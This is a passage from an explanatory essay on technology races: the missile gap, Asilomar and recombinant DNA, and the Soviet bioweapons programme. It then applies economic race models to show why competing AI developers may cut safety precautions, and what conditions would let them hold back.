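The error came mainly from ignorance. American intelligence could monitor Soviet test flights but not the vast areas where the army might be deploying missiles. Analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, according to the CIA's history, but defence planners needed them. The analysts also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missiles did not mean there were none. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

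Self-interest made the estimates of Soviet missiles worse. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each military service knew the estimates would affect its share of the budget. In 1960 Army and Navy intelligence expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which operated America's ICBMs, expected about 200. The CIA's figure fell in between, and all of these estimates were too high.

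The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Bird and Bird conclude that it was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, and his administration went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles although it knew by late 1961 that the gap did not exist. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have built so large an arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead made the build-up larger and faster, but it was not the only cause, since American work on long-range missiles had begun before Sputnik.

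The Soviet force then grew as well. A later estimate released by the State Department put it at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better model. If so, much of the later growth would have happened even without the American buildup.

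Satellite photographs corrected the error. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Yet in September 1961 the Air Force's intelligence chief put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. One of his four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a substantial ICBM force. It is hard to settle such a question with photographs when a rival's hostility counts as evidence of its strength.

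Better information ended the scare but not the arms race. Satellites helped make the first, modest limits on missile numbers possible in 1972, because each side could count the other's launchers without asking permission. Tomasik cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who found that up to 1986 no arms agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build.

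### Recombinant DNA

Biologists handled a frightening discovery differently in the 1970s. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. At Stanford University, Paul Berg had joined DNA from a virus that can cause tumours to bacterial DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg stopped the work because he could not be sure that his staff were safe.

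Other laboratories kept going, and by the summer of 1973 one team had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine found that everyone observed the pause.

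The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. It did not try to decide whether the research was safe, because nobody knew. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, instead set out the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. They described four levels:

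- Minimal risk: laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, and prompt disinfection.
- Low risk: access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that might release droplets.
- Moderate risk: gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- High risk: air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all waste and exhaust air.

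Participants advised against some experiments for the time being, at any level of containment. These included copying genes for toxins or from highly dangerous microbes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make a harmful product. The rules were to be stricter at first and change as knowledge improved. Participants also promised to share safer strains of bacteria freely. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar formal guidelines. For some riskier work, the guidelines required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside a laboratory.

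Restraint in recombinant DNA research worked partly because of scientists' goodwill, but their incentives also favoured it. The NIH funded the vast majority of the American projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke its rules. The general pause lasted only seven months, from the letter calling for it to the Asilomar conference. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, adds that participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want others to set the rules for them. Federal, state and local legislators proposed various controls, but none became law.

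The dangers also turned out to be small. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, and Berg reported that by 2004 researchers had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. So Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause and agree on graded precautions while they are uncertain. It doesn't show whether they would have kept to a ten-year pause if the dangers had proved real. Berg doubted that the model would work as well for later disputes, which often involve economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement.

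### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Asilomar organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. The Soviet Union was already applying the same science to weapons.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before countries began signing the treaty in April 1972. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

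Ambition within Soviet science helped bring this about. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov thought the quickest way to get money for it was to promise new weapons. He reportedly said that the Party would pay nothing for ten medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that Ovchinnikov was the most influential advocate. A decade later, Robert Kahn of DARPA used fear of Japan in a similar way to win funding, though for a lawful programme.

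Zilinskas also thinks that distrust mattered. Many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The security service told Soviet scientists that the United States was still developing such weapons. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the Army had used a double agent to feed Moscow false claims of a secret American programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that these claims did not affect the Soviet decision. Top intelligence officers probably knew the truth, so the distrust may partly have been an excuse.

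Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the director of one of its laboratories defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military sites were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

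Inspection rights in the 1972 treaty would have made cheating riskier, but they might not have prevented it. Many of the plants were officially civilian, and equipment for growing microbes can make vaccines as well as weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers without Soviet consent, but inspectors would have needed to go inside the plants, and Russia promised access in the 1990s and then refused it. The ban mainly restrained countries that intended to obey it, although Tomasik includes biological weapons among the technologies that countries have successfully banned.

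### Which features mattered

The most useful comparison is between Asilomar and the Soviet programme, because the science was the same. Open laboratories in the West had one dominant funder, no military sponsor, and colleagues who knew what they were working on, while the Soviet laboratories had a military sponsor and worked in almost complete secrecy. This suggests that research became a contest mainly because it had military value and rivals could not easily see each other's work.

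The number of competitors seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Two countries were enough for the missile race, while scientists in many laboratories managed to pause gene research. Cost doesn't explain the outcomes well either, since researchers paused gene research even though it was cheap, and governments built the bomb despite its enormous expense. But high cost limited who could take part, which later made agreements easier to negotiate and check. Commercial stakes were small in all four cases, although Joliot's hopes for nuclear power contributed to the collapse of the first attempt at secrecy.

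These conclusions are tentative. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, and they are not independent, since the missile gap grew directly out of the race for the bomb. Each case is also famous because something dramatic happened. Historians write much less about weapons that governments quietly decided not to build, so famous cases probably make races look more common than they are. Chance also mattered. If Joliot had answered differently in April 1939, the British and German programmes might have started later.

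Hatz makes a more modest case for such comparisons. A nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still be useful to study if we understand why it would fail, and the history shows that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before.

### How AI compares

| Feature | Nuclear and missile races | Gene research in 1975 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high and obvious | Left off the agenda | High, but mixed with civilian uses |
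| Competitors | A few states | Many laboratories | A few leading companies, with others following |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low | Very high at the frontier, lower for followers |
| Visibility of cheating | Low until satellites, then good for missiles | Fairly high among colleagues | Good for large data centres, poor for what they are computing |
| Commercial stakes | Small beside the military ones | Small | Very large |

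AI's military value makes it more like the nuclear cases. But as Hatz notes, researchers tend not to call the whole contest an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not one type of weapon. Its generality makes restraint harder in one respect. Countries could negotiate over bombs or missiles without involving most of the economy, but a limit on general AI models would also affect medicine, software and office work.

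The number of competitors and the cost of entry are less clear-cut. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which should make an agreement easier to reach. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control them much as governments control uranium and plutonium. But chips have many ordinary uses. Anyone who obtains a copy of a finished model can also run it without repeating the training, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories after it stole plans for a bomb.

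Cheating on an AI agreement would be partly visible. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply, as they could a missile site. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers, which is closer to the problem of the Soviet vaccine plants. Secrecy also makes errors like the missile gap possible, and the United States could either overestimate or underestimate Chinese AI.

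The biggest difference between AI and recombinant DNA research in 1975 is the commercial stakes. The scientists at Asilomar agreed on their rules a year before the founding of Genentech, the first major company based on recombinant DNA, and most of the Americans among them depended on one public funder. In 2017, AI researchers deliberately met at the same conference centre to draw up the Asilomar AI principles. By then Google had owned DeepMind for three years, and no public agency could enforce the principles by cutting off a company's funding.

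## Why would rivals take fewer precautions than they want to?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why developers might cut corners on safety against their own wishes. It describes a contest in which every team fears the same disaster, and the teams would on average do better if all of them took full precautions. They take fewer because each team can improve its chances of winning by being slightly less careful than the others. The Asilomar AI principles, published a few years later, call for developers not to cut corners on safety.

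### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, meaning its skill and resources, is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ (mu) equally likely. The team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

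Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the team's enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity therefore depends on how bad a disaster would be, as well as on how teams feel about each other. In the first section's example of two laboratories, arriving first was worth 10 points and arriving second 2, a difference of 8. If a disaster is worth 0 points, victory and disaster are 10 points apart, and enmity is 8/10, or 0.8. If a disaster is worth −70, they are 80 points apart, and enmity falls to 8/80, or 0.1.

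The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is 1, that equals the skill gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. When μ is 10, it is only a tenth of the gap, so a weak team can't close much of it by being reckless.

### Finding the equilibrium

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Nothing distinguishes the teams, so we can look for an equilibrium in which all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

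Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The team gains ε × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The team loses ε/n.

If the gain is larger than the loss, the team will cut its precautions, and if it is smaller, the team will add to them. The teams stop adjusting only when the two are equal:

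se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en).

When the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions as enmity rises, because winning matters more to them. They also take fewer as the number of teams rises, because only the winner's carelessness matters and each team is less likely to win.

With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its expected result falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

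Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might lower their precautions in small steps. If both teams start with full precautions and take turns choosing the safety level that is best for them given the other's level, the first team lowers its safety to about 0.82. The second responds with 0.70, the first with 0.62 and the second with 0.57, and they continue towards 0.5. The first cut raises that team's expected result only from 0.50 to 0.54, but it starts a series of cuts that halves the expected result for both teams.

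### What happens when teams know more

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses a level of precautions s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they would rarely win otherwise, so they lose little by making a victory more dangerous.

In the public-information case, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could catch up by taking fewer precautions than the leader, but it would then win with a more dangerous AI. The leader can add precautions until catching up becomes worthwhile for its rival, which gives s = Δ/e, again up to 1. At enmity 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 can add precautions only up to a safety level of 0.2.

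The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. They are useful for comparing one situation with another.

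### Enmity

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, and removes it entirely when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, even their own. But that last case is exactly on the boundary between no risk and some risk, so any more enmity would bring the risk back. At enmity 0.6, it would be 17 per cent.

The private-information result is also odd because the formula still gives a risk of about 33 per cent for two teams as enmity approaches zero, although teams with no enmity have no reason to cut precautions. In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, so even a very slight preference for winning leads weak teams to cut precautions to get ahead of each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. In that version,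 states that care very little who wins take full precautions, which is more believable.

They also distinguish two sources of enmity. Two states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be dangerous even against a mild rival. They expect states racing to build the next fighter jet to skip few precautions, because coming second would do them little harm. If they are right, friendlier relations would only partly reduce enmity over advanced AI.

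### The number of teams

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three columns. With public information, for instance, the average lead of the best team over the second falls from 1/3 to 1/6, so the leader can take only half as many precautions and stay ahead. With private information, however, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to beat four others.

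In most later models, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

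Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the pressure to hurry comes from wanting to win. In the model, a laboratory hurries partly to win the commercial prize and partly because it bears only some of the extra danger its speed creates for everyone. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe.

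Gan attributes 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, or 44 per cent if racing carries only a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest must be if real laboratories race at that speed, but it isn't evidence that they do. It also suggests that self-interested concern about disaster won't slow developers much while a large prize remains.

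### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues make the surprising claim in their summary that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The table supports only part of this. Ignorance is safest in every row, but public information is no worse than private information in the first two rows and is safer in the third. They note that the order depends on enmity, but it also depends on μ. With two teams at enmity 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 makes the risk 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information.

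A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if it is weak, but a team that also knows its rivals' capabilities cuts them if the contest is close, even if it is strong. Publishing every team's capability can therefore lead teams to take more precautions when they are unequal and fewer when they are closely matched.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck also matters, and they use a number, m, to measure how reliably the team with the higher score wins. At m = 0 the winner is random, and at m = 6 a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below. They think m usually rises as a technology matures. For example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 the American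 government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples fit their model loosely. They think reliable Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap. In another example, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But they chose these cases to illustrate the model, and the missile build-up was mainly a decision about how many weapons to have, not about whether to skip safety checks.

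Knowing a rival's capability is also different from having its research. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is an ideal case, and Gan notes that real releases come late, that laboratories keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Still, the 2013 result is not an argument against open science, because the teams in that model learn each other's capabilities but not each other's methods.

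### How much depends on the assumptions

The teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust, as the two firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The model's teams also calculate perfectly, which real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people actually choose.

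Nobody in the model can enforce an agreement either. Much of the result depends on this assumption, since two teams at enmity 1 with no information would each double their expected result if they could bind themselves to full precautions. Both therefore have a selfish reason to want a binding rule. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI companies that ask for regulation, so such requests are weak evidence of either good or bad motives. Some bargains might not need an enforcer. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the deal because it does better that way.

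The model understates the risk by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, when a losing team may also run dangerous experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and find that both sides then take fewer, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. By their formula, if winner and loser matter equally, two teams at enmity 1 with no information lower their safety from 0.5 to 0.25, which raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

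The model also leaves out customers. A company whose product causes harm may lose business or have to pay damages. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) include such liability in *AI Safety and Competition* and find that rivalry can even make companies too slow to launch. In their model, two firms can each launch an AI product early or spend more time testing it. A large advantage from being first can push both to launch too soon. But if their technologies are similar and testing reveals little, each may wait to learn from the other's launch whether the product is safe. If the technology is likely enough to be unsafe, neither launches early.

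This account fits well for faults that show up in use and that a company can fix by withdrawing the product, which Choi and colleagues assume is possible. It fits a loss of control much less well, because the company might have nothing left to withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

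### What if safety makes the product better?

The 2013 model also assumes that every gain in safety slows a developer down, but much alignment work doesn't seem to involve that tradeoff. A model that follows instructions accurately and doesn't invent facts is closer to what its developers intend and easier to sell. When safety work gives a company an advantage, competition should lead to more of it.

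Studies differ on how much safety training weakens a model's other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training restored safe behaviour in models already trained to reason through problems, but made them worse at reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding artificially written text to the material a model first learns from improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure the loss of usefulness in each case rather than assume there must be one.

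Suppose that in the 2013 model each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. Teams then gain half as much from cutting precautions, and the formulas for s give twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. The risks for two teams at enmity 1 fall from 50, 67 and 67 per cent to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, every team takes full precautions. So the objection is right that it matters a great deal how much safety lowers a team's score, and research that reduces this loss is valuable even if nobody's motives change.

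But alignment includes different kinds of work, and some hold a company back more than others. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates the danger of AI that is bad at its task from the danger of AI that is very good at the wrong one. Work on the first makes AI more competent, which is why people worried about an AI takeover may object to it. Other precautions simply put a company at a disadvantage. A three-month delay for testing sets it back three months, however good the tests are, and customers can't see whether it has protected its models from theft.

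A company will take the precautions that pay for themselves whether or not it has rivals. The 2013 result still applies to the rest, and rivalry may shift effort from unprofitable precautions to profitable ones. A developer could then spend more on alignment each year while shortening its pre-release tests. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei describes the company's early research into the inner workings of AI models as safety work without a commercial return. That suggests the pressure is not overwhelming, at least for research that doesn't delay a product.

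Making safety easier to achieve can also encourage people to take more risks, as better brakes may encourage drivers to go faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, finds that this response can weaken or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer. The 2013 model excludes this response because its teams can't respond to greater safety by building something more dangerous.

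### Why benevolent teams cut precautions too

In the two-laboratory example, benevolent teams could fall into the trap because each trusted its own values more than its rival's, which the 2013 model counts as enmity. But benevolent teams may cut precautions even when they agree about values. Suppose a team has no enmity and wants only to avoid a disaster, but believes its one rival takes no precautions. Suppose also that μ is 1 and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If the careful team keeps full precautions, the rival always wins and disaster is certain. Under the model's scoring rule, the careful team does best by lowering its safety level to 1/3. It then wins 22 per cent of the time, and if it is right about its rival, cutting precautions is the right decision because the chance of a good outcome rises from zero to about 7 per cent.

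If the team is wrong about its rival, and the rival is equally well-meaning and believes the same thing about the team, both choose a precaution level of 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. The risk is as high as it is for two enemies who know each other's capabilities, even though these two teams want the same thing and would have taken full precautions if they had trusted each other.

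A less extreme belief has a weaker effect in the same direction. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that strongly fears a disaster takes fewer precautions when racing a rival that fears it less than when racing one that shares its fear. They expect democracies to be more careful than autocracies, so they conclude that a democracy would take fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy.

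People at AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In June 2026, Anthropic declined to call for a pause by a single company, arguing that this would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). The next month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. They said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

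Under the model, we would expect well-meaning developers to make these statements, but a company that simply wanted to win could make them too. Anthropic's conditions for a slowdown are more informative, because it asked for laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and for each to be able to check that the others had stopped. Such checks would help the two mistaken teams above, because each team would learn how careful its rival was. That information lowers the danger in their example, whereas in the 2013 model, information about how capable a rival is can raise the danger.

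## Can rivals who fear the same disaster hold back?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why people who say they want to slow down together find it so hard.

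The 2013 race model can't show whether rivals who fear the same disaster can hold back, because its teams never react to each other. In models where developers can see a rival change pace and respond, they can sometimes hold back without anyone forcing them to, although a race is often also possible.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the same two economists, models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. A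 disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm racing at full speed adds α (alpha) to the growth rate of its own profits and subtracts β (beta) from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together, at a rate of α − β if both race at full speed.

Suppose the hazard has a constant value, λ (lambda), whenever capability is above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can both race, or they can both keep pace with safety. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current annual profit is worth:

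- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race, since profits grow quickly but a disaster may end them.
- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, since profits grow more slowly but there is no hazard.

Pacing is worth more when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

For example, suppose the discount rate is 0.15, net profit growth is 0.10 and g is 0.5, so that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Pacing together is worth 10 times current annual profit. Racing together is worth 20 times current annual profit if there is no hazard, 10 times if the hazard is 5 per cent a year, and 6.7 times if it is 10 per cent. So pacing together is worth more than racing together once the hazard exceeds 5 per cent a year.

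That comparison shows which path both firms prefer. The two economists check separately whether each path is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it alone. They find three regions. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the regions are as follows.

| Hazard a year | Possible equilibria | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown |
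| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Each firm does best by matching the other |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A firm in the lead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches 5 per cent, the same level at which both firms start to prefer it. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 10 per cent here. This threshold equals the growth in its own profits that a leader gives up by slowing from full speed to the speed of safety. In return, the leader avoids the hazard until its rival catches up.

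In the middle region, the firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants. The region's width is (1 − g)β, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. Pacing can also last there if both firms pace until one speeds up and then race forever, because each firm expects that speeding up would start a race. They need no contract or regulator, but each must expect the other to hold back, and the model doesn't determine whether they will have that expectation.

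Restraint can also become impossible if the firms put it off for too long. If capability is already above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until safety catches up. With a hazard of 8 per cent, the firms in the example prefer to wait only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. Otherwise, they would rather keep racing and accept the risk.

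The model is too pessimistic in assuming that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. At a hazard of 4 per cent they race, even though this gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. A firm that also cared about other people would be more willing to stop. The model is also too simple, because the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Neither firm can choose to do more safety research, and the model doesn't explain who pays for that research. Faster safety progress would help. If g were 0.8 in the example, pacing would become possible at a hazard of 2 per cent.

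### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them. An extension of the model adds a fixed delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

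Pacing is impossible at low hazards and possible at high ones, whatever the length of the delay. At hazards in between, it is possible only if the delay is no longer than a certain limit. In the example, the paper's formula gives a limit of about one year for a hazard of 5.5 per cent, two years for 6 per cent and eight years for 8 per cent. Secrecy therefore does most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

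These delays are longer than the months that companies usually keep a model to themselves, but the example's growth rates are slow for AI. If every rate were ten times higher, the longest tolerable delays would be ten times shorter, roughly one to ten months. The two economists suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, work inside the company.

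### How much speed does competition add?

Gan's model of November 2026 illustrates how large the gap between racing and restraint might be. Each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. As the previous section reported, the laboratories take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists if they race, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and 69 months if they follow a common rule. Gan calls the time to reach such AI the takeoff period.

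In the model, laboratories that race each put half their compute into capability research. Under the common rule they would put in only 0.06 per cent, so the rule is close to a pause. The risk would then be about 6 per cent, or about 4 per cent if every laboratory also had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety research. The laboratories still reach the end because compute keeps doubling every six months.

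The three laboratories together lose 0.25 per cent of their value by waiting one more month, because they discount later profits. They should therefore accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard of the takeoff period by at least 0.0025, which is roughly a quarter of a percentage point of risk when the risk is small.

A laboratory deciding alone needs a much larger reduction before it will wait. Its caution protects all three laboratories, but it counts only its own third of the benefit, so the reduction must be three times as large, or 0.0075. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075. The total is about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction the three would need if they decided together. The gap is this large even though the contest is not especially fierce. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the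 prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

Gan then removes the two pressures one at a time.

| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger that its own research adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed, but each counts only its own share of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
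| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count the danger it imposes on the others, removing the contest closes only 39 per cent. The 65 per cent in the previous section is the average of the two. The order matters because the two pressures multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as if every advantage of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. So asking which pressure is to blame isn't very meaningful. With either one alone, the laboratories would spend less than a tenth of what they spend on capability research in the race.

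Rivals may struggle to keep to a common rule for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best rule would give 30 months and a 47 per cent risk, which is much lower than 75 per cent but still far from safe.

### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent and still finish in about 20 months. They slow down a little because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize, and extra speed adds less to that chance. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The careful laboratory's own work is much safer, but either rival can still cause a catastrophe that destroys all three.

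Requiring more safety research without limiting speed would also reduce the risk less than hoped. If all three laboratories had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their compute, they would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the compute from their customers. The risk would fall only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

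### What full openness would do

As the previous section noted, Gan's laboratories would in theory slow to the common rule's pace if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and win the prize by speed. Publishing also makes each laboratory take into account the danger it imposes on the others, because all three work from one shared frontier. When one laboratory does more research, it advances the frontier and raises the danger for all three in the same proportion, so it weighs an earlier arrival against the danger just as the three would if they decided together.

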